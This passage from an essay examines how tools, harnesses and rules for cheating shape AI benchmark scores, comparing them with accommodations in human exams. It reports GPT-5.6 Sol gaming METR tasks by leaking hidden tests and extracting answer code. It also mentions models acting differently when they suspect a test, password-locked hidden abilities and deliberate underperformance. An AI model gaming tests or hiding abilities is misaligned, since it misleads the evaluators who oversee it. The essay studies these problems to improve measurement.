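*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* is less concerned, arguing that almost all high-school students would still score zero with most of Tao's aids, so the missing details matter mainly for comparing models. This is a fair point about the typical student, but Tao was writing about students already near medal standard, and for a system near that standard the conditions could decide the medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an example. In a test by the website MathArena, it produced no completely correct solutions to the 2025 problems. Other researchers claimed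 to get solutions to five of the six from the same model by adding a series of prompting steps, though it is unclear how much their prompts helped with the mathematics.

The exam was also a weak test of the two leading systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that an Olympiad usually has two hard problems and that the 2025 exam had only one. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Scientific American reported that only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher than they did. With so few hard problems, even perfectly documented conditions would have revealed little about the limits of the systems' abilities.

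### Differential boost between items

Testing for a differential boost in humans requires a comparison group. A model has no diagnosis apart from its scores, and another model is a poor comparison group because it may also differ in every other ability. Evaluators could compare items instead, though this is an adaptation of the human design and not an established procedure.

The evaluator writes items in matched pairs. Both members of a pair need the same target skill, but only one needs the access skill that the aid is supposed to replace. The same model answers all of them with and without the aid, and

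boost = (A₁ − A₀) − (M₁ − M₀)

where A is the average on the items that need the access skill, M is the average on their matched partners, and 0 and 1 mean without and with the aid, as before.

For compaction in ARC-AGI-3, each pair could be two versions of one game that reveals a rule in its opening moves, such as that a red switch opens the gate. The player would need the rule immediately in the first version, but only after 60 uneventful moves in the second. By then, the official harness, as OpenAI described it, would have dropped the opening frames. The figures below are invented.

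| Possible result | Rule needed after 60 moves | Rule needed at once | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction restores lost memory | 30% → 68% (+38) | 70% → 72% (+2) | 36 |
| Compaction helps in some other way | 30% → 50% (+20) | 60% → 80% (+20) | 0 |

In the second case, the feature might still be useful, for instance if clearing clutter from the context improves the model's reasoning, but an evaluator could not justify it as a remedy for forgetting.

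This experiment is easier to run on models in one way, because the same weights can take every item under both conditions, as in EngTrace. But if the difference in gains within a pair has a standard deviation of 50 points, 100 pairs give a standard error of 5 points, so a boost of less than about 10 points could be noise. Fewer pairs would make the standard error larger, and ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games.

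The evaluator also has to classify the items before testing. Labeling the games that the model failed as the ones with a barrier would be circular, and scores on those games would probably rise on a second run by luck alone. Ceiling effects are a problem here, as they are with people. As with the spelling test and the dictionary, a boost would not show that the model still had to use the target skill itself. A program that solved every game for the model would produce a large boost if the matched items were already easy.

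Published experiments of exactly this form seem to be rare. Davies and colleagues came close with people. They found that the gains from open resources on recall questions and on other questions differed by only 1.7 points, although different students sat the two exams. *Continual-ARC* has part of the structure, since memory can help only when a model returns to a task. After one agent had met every task, it still used 13.6% of its budget per solved task, against 17.5% in a comparison run. An agent with perfect memory would have used none. The Duke experiment compares a familiar game with an unfamiliar one. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on both without the harness, so the harness added 97.1 points on the familiar game and nothing on the unfamiliar one. However, the games were not a matched pair, and the harness probably supplied a strategy for the familiar one, so the difference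 is not evidence that the harness removed a barrier.

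## Keeping scores comparable when the rules differ

People will compare candidates' scores even when the candidates took a test under different rules. The National Research Council suggests asking whether the versions of the test measure the same construct and, if so, whether they are equally difficult and precise. Examiners can often correct for a difference in difficulty, but no adjustment can turn a score for one construct into a score for another, such as a listening score into a reading score.

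### Flags on scores earned with extra time

Until the early 2000s, the College Board printed "Nonstandard Administration" on the reports of SAT scores earned with extra time. ETS put similar notes on scores from the GRE and other admission tests. Admissions officers who saw such a note knew that the testing conditions had differed, but not how.

Supporters of flags argued that colleges needed to know which scores came from accommodated tests, because those scores might not mean the same thing as standard ones. The evidence was mixed. The National Research Council lists a 1998 study by Ziomek and Andrews in which students with learning disabilities who retook a test with extra time gained three times as much as ordinary retakers. It also lists a 1986 study by Braun, Ragosta and Kaplan in which accommodated scores predicted later results about as well as standard scores did, though slightly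 less well for students with learning disabilities.

Opponents objected that a flag disclosed a disability the candidate might want to keep private, and could deter students from asking for time they needed. Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands and had taken the GMAT business-school test with extra time, sued ETS over its flag. ETS settled in 2001 and agreed to stop flagging extra time on the GMAT, the GRE and several other tests. The College Board then convened an expert panel on the SAT. A majority of the panel recommended the same change, and the College Board stopped flagging extra time in 2003.

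The 1999 edition of the *Standards* advised against flagging scores from modified tests when examiners had credible evidence that they were comparable to regular scores. Without that evidence, examiners were to describe the modification, if the law allowed. The evidence on extra time was incomplete, so the dispute was largely about whether the burden of uncertainty should fall on candidates with disabilities, whose scores would be flagged, or on colleges and other applicants if there were no flag.

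The label "with tools" in AI developers' tables works like a flag. The privacy objection hardly applies to it, so developers have much less reason than exam boards to omit the conditions. But the label is as vague as the old SAT wording, because "tools" may mean a Python interpreter, the open web or both. Headline figures may have no label at all. For example, OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% from ARC-AGI-3's Provider Adapter harness, without naming the harness there.

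Mixing conditions on a leaderboard is harder to fix than a missing label. ETS could propose adding about four points to the GRE questions that a calculator affected. No single constant would convert closed-book scores on Humanity's Last Exam into scores with tools, because the four models compared earlier gained anywhere from 8 to 20 points. Leaderboard operators can list the conditions in separate columns or run every model under the same condition.

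### Parallel samples in the national assessment

NAEP has run since 1969, and its value depends on comparing one year with another. In *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*, Tindal (2025) quotes the adage NAEP staff worked by, "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure." In the 1990s, however, NAEP came under pressure to include more pupils with disabilities and more English learners, many of whom needed accommodations.

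In 1996 NAEP tested three samples, according to an account by John Mazzeo of ETS that the National Research Council summarizes in *Reporting Test Results for Students with Disabilities and English-Language Learners* (2002).

| Sample | Rules on whom to include | Accommodations |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | old | not allowed |
| S2 | new | not allowed |
| S3 | new | allowed |

Comparing S1 with S2 isolates the effect of the new inclusion rules, and comparing S2 with S3 isolates the effect of accommodations. Among pupils with disabilities, the new rules alone made little difference to participation, but accommodations increased it.

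The researchers also checked whether individual items behaved differently for accommodated pupils. An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability. In fourth-grade science, 37% of items showed it between accommodated pupils and pupils tested under standard conditions, compared with 10% between African American and white pupils. In twelfth-grade science, the figures were 28% and 12%. These results are a reason not to treat accommodated scores as interchangeable with others, but they do not show that the accommodations caused the differences, because the accommodated pupils also had a disability or limited English.

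To measure how much two samples would differ by chance, the researchers took an S2 sample, in which all pupils had been tested under the same rules, split it at random into halves, and compared the average scores of various groups of pupils. In science they found nine differences between the halves and only five between S2 and S3. Allowing accommodations therefore moved the averages no more than chance did. This is reassuring about the national trend, but it is weak evidence about accommodated pupils themselves, because there were too few of them to move a national average much.

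In the 1998 reading assessment, the researchers split each participating state's schools between S2 and S3. Participation was up to 5% higher in S3, and average scores were up to 4 points lower. In most states, a larger rise in participation went with a lower average. Mazzeo suspected that including more pupils lowers the average. This is plausible, but some of the drops look too large for it to be the only cause. If 95 pupils average 220 points and a state adds five more, those five would have to average 140 to lower the overall average by 4 points. That is 80 points below the others, a very large gap on NAEP's 500-point scale. Chance differences between the two sets of schools probably contributed too.

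Because NAEP tested both samples in the same year, it could keep its trend line. If a state averages 224 under the old rules and 221 under the new ones, a score of 223 under the new rules two years later is a rise of 2 points, although it looks like a fall of 1. By 2002, NAEP offered accommodations in every subject. When it moved its mathematics and reading tests from paper to tablets in 2017, it used the same method, giving the assessment in both forms in a bridge study. NAEP could not hold the new conditions constant either, because, according to Tindal, the tablets began to break down and their manufacturer eventually stopped making the model.

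Mazzeo's half-samples are worth copying even though an evaluator can run the same weights in an old and a new harness. Running the old harness twice shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

### Giving an item a new difficulty

If an aid makes some questions easier, examiners can recalibrate them by estimating each one's difficulty under the new condition. This requires a link between the two sets of scores. The Rasch model described earlier depends only on the gap between a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty, so each analysis can set the zero of its scale anywhere. Analysts often set it at the candidates' average ability, which makes a question look easier in a more able group even if the question hasn't changed.

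In this invented example, one group answers four questions without a book and another group answers the same questions with one. Questions A, B and C require reasoning that the book does not help with, and D asks for a fact in the book's index.

| Question | Closed-book difficulty | Open-book difficulty, before linking | Open-book difficulty, after adding 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
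| B | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.5 | −2.1 | −1.5 |

A, B and C each look 0.6 easier in the second analysis. Since the book cannot help with them, the examiners attribute this to the second group's higher ability and add 0.6 to all four difficulties. After this adjustment, D is 2.0 units easier with the book. A candidate with an ability of 0.5 has a 50% chance of answering it without the book and an 88% chance with it.

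If a candidate answers any three of the four questions correctly, using D's new difficulty lowers their estimated ability from 1.36 to 0.94. If the examiners kept the old difficulty, candidates with the book would get credit for answering a hard question that the book had made easy.

Linking through the wrong questions causes errors in the results for other questions. If the examiners had linked through all four questions, they would have added the average difference, 1.1, and A, B and C would each have seemed 0.5 harder with the book, as some of the family medicine questions did.

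The method also fails if the book helps equally with A, B and C, for the same reason that an anchor test misleads when only one group has a calculator. Randomly assigning candidates to the two conditions avoids this. The groups then have the same average ability apart from chance, so any shift common to all the questions must come from the book.

### Checking for a single ability

Recalibration assumes that candidates use the same ability in both conditions and that only the difficulties change. To test the assumption, examiners need the same people to take equivalent sets of questions under each condition, with half of them starting with the book and half without. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin used this kind of design, which the National Research Council describes, to study accommodations. Examiners can then correlate the two sets of scores and correct for measurement error:

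corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The reliability of a score is roughly the correlation between two equivalent tests given under the same conditions. Suppose open-book and closed-book scores correlate at 0.72, and their reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.90. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.72 / √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85. The two abilities overlap a great deal, but about 28% of the variation in one is not shared with the other. If both reliabilities had been 0.72, the corrected correlation would have been 1, and measurement error alone could explain why the scores did not correlate perfectly.

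A fuller test compares two statistical models of the answers from all conditions. One assumes each candidate has a single ability, and the other assumes a separate but correlated ability for each condition. If the second model is much better at predicting answers that were held back from fitting, the conditions probably measure different things. Researchers can't determine this by fitting a one-ability model to each condition separately, as the read-aloud reading test showed.

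These methods need care when the candidates are AI models. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) took the factor models that psychologists use for human abilities and fitted them to results from a public leaderboard of language models. One factor dominated, and it seemed to reflect little more than the models' size. Closed-book scores and scores with search could therefore correlate strongly across models just because large models do better at both. An evaluator could compare models of similar size or include size in the analysis. Kearns did the latter in a new statistical model, which fitted the data better by several measures and removed the dominant factor.

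### How METR revised its time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known series of AI measurements. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR (2026) gives the model's chance of completing a task as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula for test items with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the model and not the question. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, its chance is 50% on a 12-hour task, about 70% on a 3-hour task and 80% on one of about 70 minutes.

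Measuring every task by how long humans take to complete it puts all tasks on one scale, so METR can add tasks without giving them all to every earlier model. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which changed both the task suite and the software for running the tests (METR, 2026). METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. It also replaced Vivaria, its own software, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

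A new score could reflect either change, so METR ran a bridge study. It tested five models on the old tasks in both software systems, and three of them on the new tasks in both as well. The table gives those three models' time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
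| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The switch from Vivaria to Inspect seems to have lowered o3's estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. The confidence intervals are wide, but they mostly reflect uncertainty about the choice of tasks, which was the same in both systems. METR therefore compared scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate instead rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the overall change. That seems right for the series as a whole, but the switch could still mislead a reader comparing two models.

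With the new tasks, METR's estimate of how long the time horizon took to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Time horizon estimates fell for older models, by 57% for one version of GPT-4, and rose for newer ones, by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

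METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the original series on the new test, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it kept the old estimates and joined them to the new ones. It ran two other models on the new tasks in the old software before their developers retired them. An evaluator has to run a bridge study while the old conditions or models are still available, as NAEP did when it moved to tablets.

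METR's staff choose a harness for each model instead of using the same one for all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they try options on a small set of development tasks, then run the main tests on separate tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR also slightly modified its usual harness for two of OpenAI's models. The aim is to bring out each model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. Tindal discusses a similar idea in human testing, which Sireci calls "understandardization", where examiners adapt the conditions to the candidate when identical conditions would distort the results. When the harness varies by model, a low score may mean a weak model or a badly chosen harness.

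In March 2026 METR changed its estimates again without testing any model. It had mistakenly penalized steep slopes when fitting the curves, and removing the penalty lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The same analysis found that other choices mattered as much. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced the estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the same model.

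The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are meant to take at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the results put only a weak upper limit on its time horizon, just as a perfect score doesn't show how much more a student could do.

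*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update published in November 2026, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If models are improving quickly at coding but slowly at judgment, the trend in a single time horizon that combines the two depends partly on the share of each kind of task in the suite.

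### When the candidate breaks the rules

Exam boards commonly cancel the score of a candidate who cheats, so they do not have to decide how many marks the copied answers were worth. An AI evaluator who wants to estimate what a model can do has to decide how much credit to give such answers.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness.

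| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that under METR's usual rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of both.

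The rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats can greatly change its success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly four times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 33% if the evaluator discards them (2 out of 6) and 60% if they count as successes. Without cheating, the model might have succeeded in all four of those runs or none, so its honest success rate could be anything from 20% to 60%. The 20% figure is a safe minimum only if the evaluator has caught every case of cheating.

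Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in its other runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

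Exam boards sometimes let a candidate retake a test under closer supervision. The AI equivalent is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR had already revised or removed some tasks that models could easily exploit. But a revised task is a new item, so METR would ideally run earlier models on it too. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so a clearer rule might change the results even if the loophole stayed open.

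### What a score report should state

According to Tindal, the *Standards* call for clear rules on instructions to candidates, time limits, item format and permitted devices. AI evaluators have begun to write similar rules. METR (2025) mentions STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. Another standard, AEF-1, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

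Any report of an AI score should include the facts below, most of which evaluators already have in their logs.

| Subject | Facts to state |
|---|---|
| System | the exact model version, harness, reasoning setting and any added instructions |
| Tools | which tools the model had, whether it had to use them, and how often it did |
| Materials | whether the evaluator supplied the text or the model searched for it, in which collection or up to what date, and which sites the evaluator blocked |
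| Time | limits on minutes, steps, tokens or cost, and what the harness did when the context was full |
| Attempts | the number of attempts per task, whether the score is an average or the best result, and how many complete runs the evaluator made |
| Rule-breaking | what counted as cheating, how the evaluator looked for it, how often it occurred, and the score under each treatment |
| People | the tools, materials and time available to any human comparison group |
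| Earlier scores | what has changed since the last report, and how the same model scored under both sets of conditions |

A report can give a score and its testing conditions in a few sentences, as in this invented example for a housing-law test: "Version 3 of the model, at medium reasoning effort in our own harness, answered 61% of 400 questions correctly in one run, with one attempt per question. It could search a fixed collection of 12,000 statutes and did so on 88% of questions. It had no internet access or code interpreter. Each attempt ended after 50 steps or 20 minutes. We reviewed all the logs and found that the model had opened the answer file on 6 questions. We counted these as wrong. Counting them as right would raise the score to 62.5%. The same version scored 57% in the harness we used last year. Lawyers with the same collection and time limit averaged 74%."

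## Choosing tool conditions to fit the claim being made

A complete score report describes the conditions a system was tested under, but doesn't show whether they suit the claim being made. The invented housing-law model scored 61% when it could search a collection of 12,000 statutes. An evaluator might want to claim that the model learned housing law in training, that a tenants' charity could rely on it for advice, that a determined user could get expert advice out of it, or that it is as good as a lawyer. The 61% could support the claim about the charity if the charity's service searched the same collection, but the other three claims each need a different test.

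The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contains advice from government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark, then define what they are measuring, because that definition limits what they can claim from the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observes that claims often name a broader ability than the benchmark measured. For example, a developer may claim "mathematical reasoning" when the test measured accuracy on mathematics problems.

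The table gives the conditions that seem to follow from each claim.

| Claim | Tools | Harness and settings | Score to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained weights have an ability | none, or only tools that do access work | minimal and fully described | average of single attempts |
| A product will work well in use | the ones the product will have | the product's own | average, with a measure of how much results vary |
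| This is the most a system could do in capable hands | any that such a user could get | the best the evaluator can find, using separate tasks | success within the number of attempts such a user could make |
| A system does as well as people | depends on what the comparison is for | limits on both sides, stated in full | the same statistic for both |

### What the trained weights can do

The best argument for closed-book testing is that it shows where an answer came from. When a model with a search engine answers correctly, it may have known the answer, worked it out from a good source or copied it from a leaked answer key. Without tools, the answer has to come from the weights and any reasoning the model does before it replies. The International Network similarly recommends measuring the components of an ability separately so that they do not confound each other, and turning off internet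 access when a test does not need it. A closed-book result also stays relevant for longer than a product score, since a developer may build many products with different tools on the same weights.

Evaluators who remove the tools still have to choose other conditions, such as how long the model can reason. GPT-5.4 mini solved many more of the engineering problems when Gull and colleagues let it reason longer, with the same weights and no tools. A model may also have abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have uncovered hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. It describes experiments that trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested which techniques could recover it. A closed-book success on an uncontaminated question is therefore good evidence that the weights have an ability,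 but a failure is much weaker evidence that they lack it.

A closed-book test fits claims about recall, or about reasoning that has to draw on recall. Some other claims about the weights don't need one. To test whether a model can apply a statute it has just read, the evaluator should supply the statute, as Krohn-Grimberghe supplied the formulas for MedCalc-Bench.

European rules rarely concern a model's weights alone. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its glossary counts a model with different tools as different versions of the same model. When a company assesses the most serious risks, it has to consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced and the most widely used. The code's comparisons between two models, however, refer to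 a single version of each. The versions a regulator has to consider therefore depend on whether the question is how dangerous a model is or whether it is more capable than last year's.

### How a product will perform in use

An evaluator who wants to predict how a product will perform should copy the conditions of its use as closely as possible. The code of practice's evaluation rules require companies to match the model's expected use, including equivalent tools and surrounding software. Companies must judge that use by the products they plan and by known products built on similar models. The International Network gives the example of an application for customers, where the prompts, interaction style and task difficulty should resemble real use. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, also includes this principle, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best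 Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*.

The charity's clients do not care whether the advice came from the model's weights or a database. A closed-book score would probably be too low for a system that searches well and too high for one that relies on bad sources, so it could rank two products in the wrong order.

Clients care whether the system works every time. Suppose a system completes a task on 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An expert willing to try five times would get at least one success 99.97% of the time, but five clients with the same problem would all get a success only 33% of the time. NIST has asked researchers which methods can separate a system's best or worst performance from its average reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of AI agents as directly relevant to the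 guidance.

Internet access makes realistic testing harder. Smith reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which wrote the draft, considers it an especially important choice because of contamination. The International Network's advice to turn it off where possible doesn't help with a product whose main job is searching the web. But a real client's question has no published answer key, so blocking leaked answers makes the test more realistic as well as more secure. Questions about recent events, like those in *LiveBrowseComp*, are even closer to what a client would ask.

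The client is also part of the test conditions. In a report on its own testing programme, NIST defines context to include the users, their goals and resources, and their physical and social surroundings, as well as the task. A client who forgets to mention that the tenancy has already ended may get bad advice from a system that answers well-written test questions perfectly. Smith notes that, according to the CAISI draft, automated benchmarks work less well for tasks that involve people or keep changing. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, describes a four-stage method for building a set of tests around an organization's own goals. This suits a claim about one product, but two organizations that follow the method may get scores they cannot compare.

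The International Network resolves part of this conflict by separating how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. Marking should always be the same across the systems compared, but prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to see each system at its best. The Network also warns that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Realistic tools can therefore still produce unrealistic behaviour, and checking whether the model mentions being tested catches only some cases.

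### The most a system could do in capable hands

Safety evaluators want to know what someone could achieve with a model if they tried hard, especially someone who wants to do harm. Most current guidance on elicitation addresses claims about this. The strongest argument for extensive elicitation is that missing a capability does more harm than wasting testing effort. If an evaluator gives a model a poor harness and the model fails to break into a test network, the developer may release it, and a skilled attacker may then build a better one.

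The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's testing body, lists the main techniques. Evaluators can:

- write prompts that encourage planning
- provide a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- generate several answers and choose the best
- put the model in a harness that guides it through repeated revisions
- have several copies criticize one another's work

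The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have. The gains probably vary a lot between techniques and tasks, but even at the lower figure, an evaluation without these techniques could seriously underestimate a model.

METR (2025) applies the same principle in an example safety framework, which draws on the EU code of practice and requires state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating models. The code itself requires companies to minimize the risk that elicitation is weak or that a model deliberately underperforms. It suggests adjusting the computation, tools and harness, and training the model further for the test. Under the code, evaluators should also be able to use the model version with the fewest safety restrictions, and at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

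"Capable hands" is too vague to determine a set of tools. The code narrows it by requiring evaluators to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing. A teenager with a laptop and a criminal group with its own programmers would need separate tests. The code is much more specific about the attackers from whom companies must protect their own systems, describing roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. A description like that would help an evaluator decide which tools to provide, how much computation to allow and how many attempts to count.

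The International Network uses the word "elicitation" more broadly than the code does. The code's definition refers to the full range of abilities that someone could probably attain. The Network says that evaluators do not always aim for that upper limit and may instead elicit the level of performance that fits what they are measuring. Two evaluators can therefore both report "strong elicitation" but mean different things, so readers need to know which definition each evaluator followed.

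Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If evaluators try many prompts and report the best result on those same questions, part of the gain is luck. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends using a handful of questions for exploration, about 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% only for the final score. That would leave about 100 of the 400 housing-law questions for the score. If the model answered 61% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 10 points, compared with 5 points for all 400. The Network says these percentages are only a starting point. What usually matters is having enough questions for tuning, so a large benchmark can keep a larger share for the score.

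Strong elicitation matters most for claims that a model cannot do something, because failed attacks are evidence of safety only to the extent that the evaluator tried as hard as an attacker would. Even then, no amount of effort can rule out a better technique. A single genuine success is enough to show that an attack is possible, even if the evaluator's harness was poor. The AI Security Institute suggests treating elicited performance as a forecast of what later models may do more easily.

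Companies report their elicitation unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the disclosure standard for chemical and biological evaluations. The reports differed noticeably from the standard, and documentation of elicitation conditions was among the weaker areas across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the EU code. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and best-of-five scoring in some evaluations of weapons-related knowledge. Both practices suit a claim about what an attacker could do, but not one about how often the product works.

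### How a system compares with people

Suppose the evaluator in the invented housing-law report had also tested the model and the lawyers without the collection.

| | Without the collection | With the collection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 38% | 61% | 23 |
| Lawyers | 52% | 74% | 22 |

The lawyers score higher than the model in both columns. A headline writer could accurately report that the model won by 9 points by comparing its score with the collection of statutes to the lawyers' score without it, but that gap would mostly reflect access to the collection.

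*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) contains the most specific recent proposals for avoiding this. A report with a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, their testing conditions, their results and any important differences from the AI test. A report without one should explain why a human baseline was not appropriate or feasible and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgment. The standard allows conditions to differ as long as the report discloses the important differences. The International Network adds that baselines should be statistically robust, since a small group may perform unusually badly on the day.

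The fairest choice of tools depends on the claim, and is not always to give both sides the same ones. If the claim is that a charity could use the system in place of a lawyer, each side should have its normal tools, which for a lawyer include paid databases and a telephone. If the claim is that the system reasons about law better than lawyers do, both should have the same texts, and the evaluator should try to make those texts equally easy for both to find. That can be difficult, because a model reads a 50-page statute in seconds. Matching people and models on memory was similarly hard in ARC-AGI-3.

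The baseline also depends on which people take the test. A model that scored 50% on GPQA would score higher than the skilled people from other fields who had web access, but lower than the experts. An evaluator claiming "human-level" performance should specify which group of people the model is being compared with.

A third comparison tests whether people do better with the system than without it. The International Network calls these human uplift studies, which measure the improvement over what people could already do, for example with an internet search. If lawyers averaged 74% with the collection and 82% with the collection and the model, the model would be useful to them, even though it scored only 61% alone. For misuse, the important comparison is with an internet search, because a model that repeats what anyone can find online adds little to the danger. These studies require many participants,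 and random assignment is as important as it was for calculators.

### Tests that make candidates learn

For all four claims, as in human testing, the test conditions should depend on what the score has to show. Some reasons for particular exam rules apply less well to AI evaluation, starting with an exam's effect on studying.

Teachers often prefer closed-book tests because students who have to remember the material learn it better. Permzadian and Cho (2023), in *Does the Format of an Assessment (Closed Book or Open Book) Affect Learning?*, reviewed the research on long-term learning. The format had mixed effects overall, but they consistently found that students forgot more slowly after closed-book tests. Students preferred open-book tests.

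Students who forget more slowly do not necessarily remember more. Permzadian and Cho define the rate of forgetting as the percentage change between an initial test and a final one. In an invented example, students who first take the test without the book score 60% and later score 54%, a loss of 10%. Students who first take it with the book score 80% and later score 60% without it, a loss of 25%, but their final score is still higher. Some of their apparent forgetting comes from losing the book. This may partly explain why the overall effect on learning was mixed while the effect on forgetting was consistent.

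Even if closed-book exams greatly improved students' learning, that would not be a reason to test a model without a book. Taking a test does not change a model's fixed weights, and a model does not study harder for a closed-book exam. The evaluator can run open-book and closed-book versions without either one affecting the other.

But the reason still applies to developers, who train the models and can see which benchmarks attract attention. They have an incentive to make models memorize more facts if the best-known leaderboards are closed-book, and to train models to search if the leaderboards allow tools. The announced rule shapes preparation, as it may have done for New York's bar candidates, but here the developer does the preparing instead of the candidate. Systems that keep notes between sessions are a partial exception to the point about fixed weights, since they can learn from a test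 much as a student does.

Tao gives another educational reason for working without tools. In a thread about automation in mathematics, he argues that students will still need to learn to do by hand what software can do, so that they can interpret its output, give it good instructions and manage when it is unavailable. He points out that naval academies still teach the trigonometry of navigation, although satellites now do the work, and that ships carry printed tables in case their instruments fail.

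This reason partly applies to models. A model without network access has to rely on its weights, and a closed-book test shows how it would do in that setting. The evidence is less favourable on whether models use their knowledge to check their tools. The small models in *MemToC* usually gave up a correct answer when a tool contradicted it, although they knew enough to spot the error. An evaluator testing whether a model catches its tools' mistakes has to include some mistakes in the test.

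### Candidates who have already read the book

Examiners who set closed-book exams for people assume that test-takers remember only some of what they read. A model may have trained on the textbook, the statute and thousands of pages discussing them, and may be able to reproduce long passages. Training on this material is different from contamination with the test questions, and it is not in itself cheating, just as a student does not cheat by reading the textbook.

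The problem also affects open-book tests. The NextGen bar exam supplies trusts and estates law that may be unfamiliar to a law graduate but is probably familiar to a model. A model could ignore the supplied text and answer from memory, in which case the test would measure recall rather than reading.

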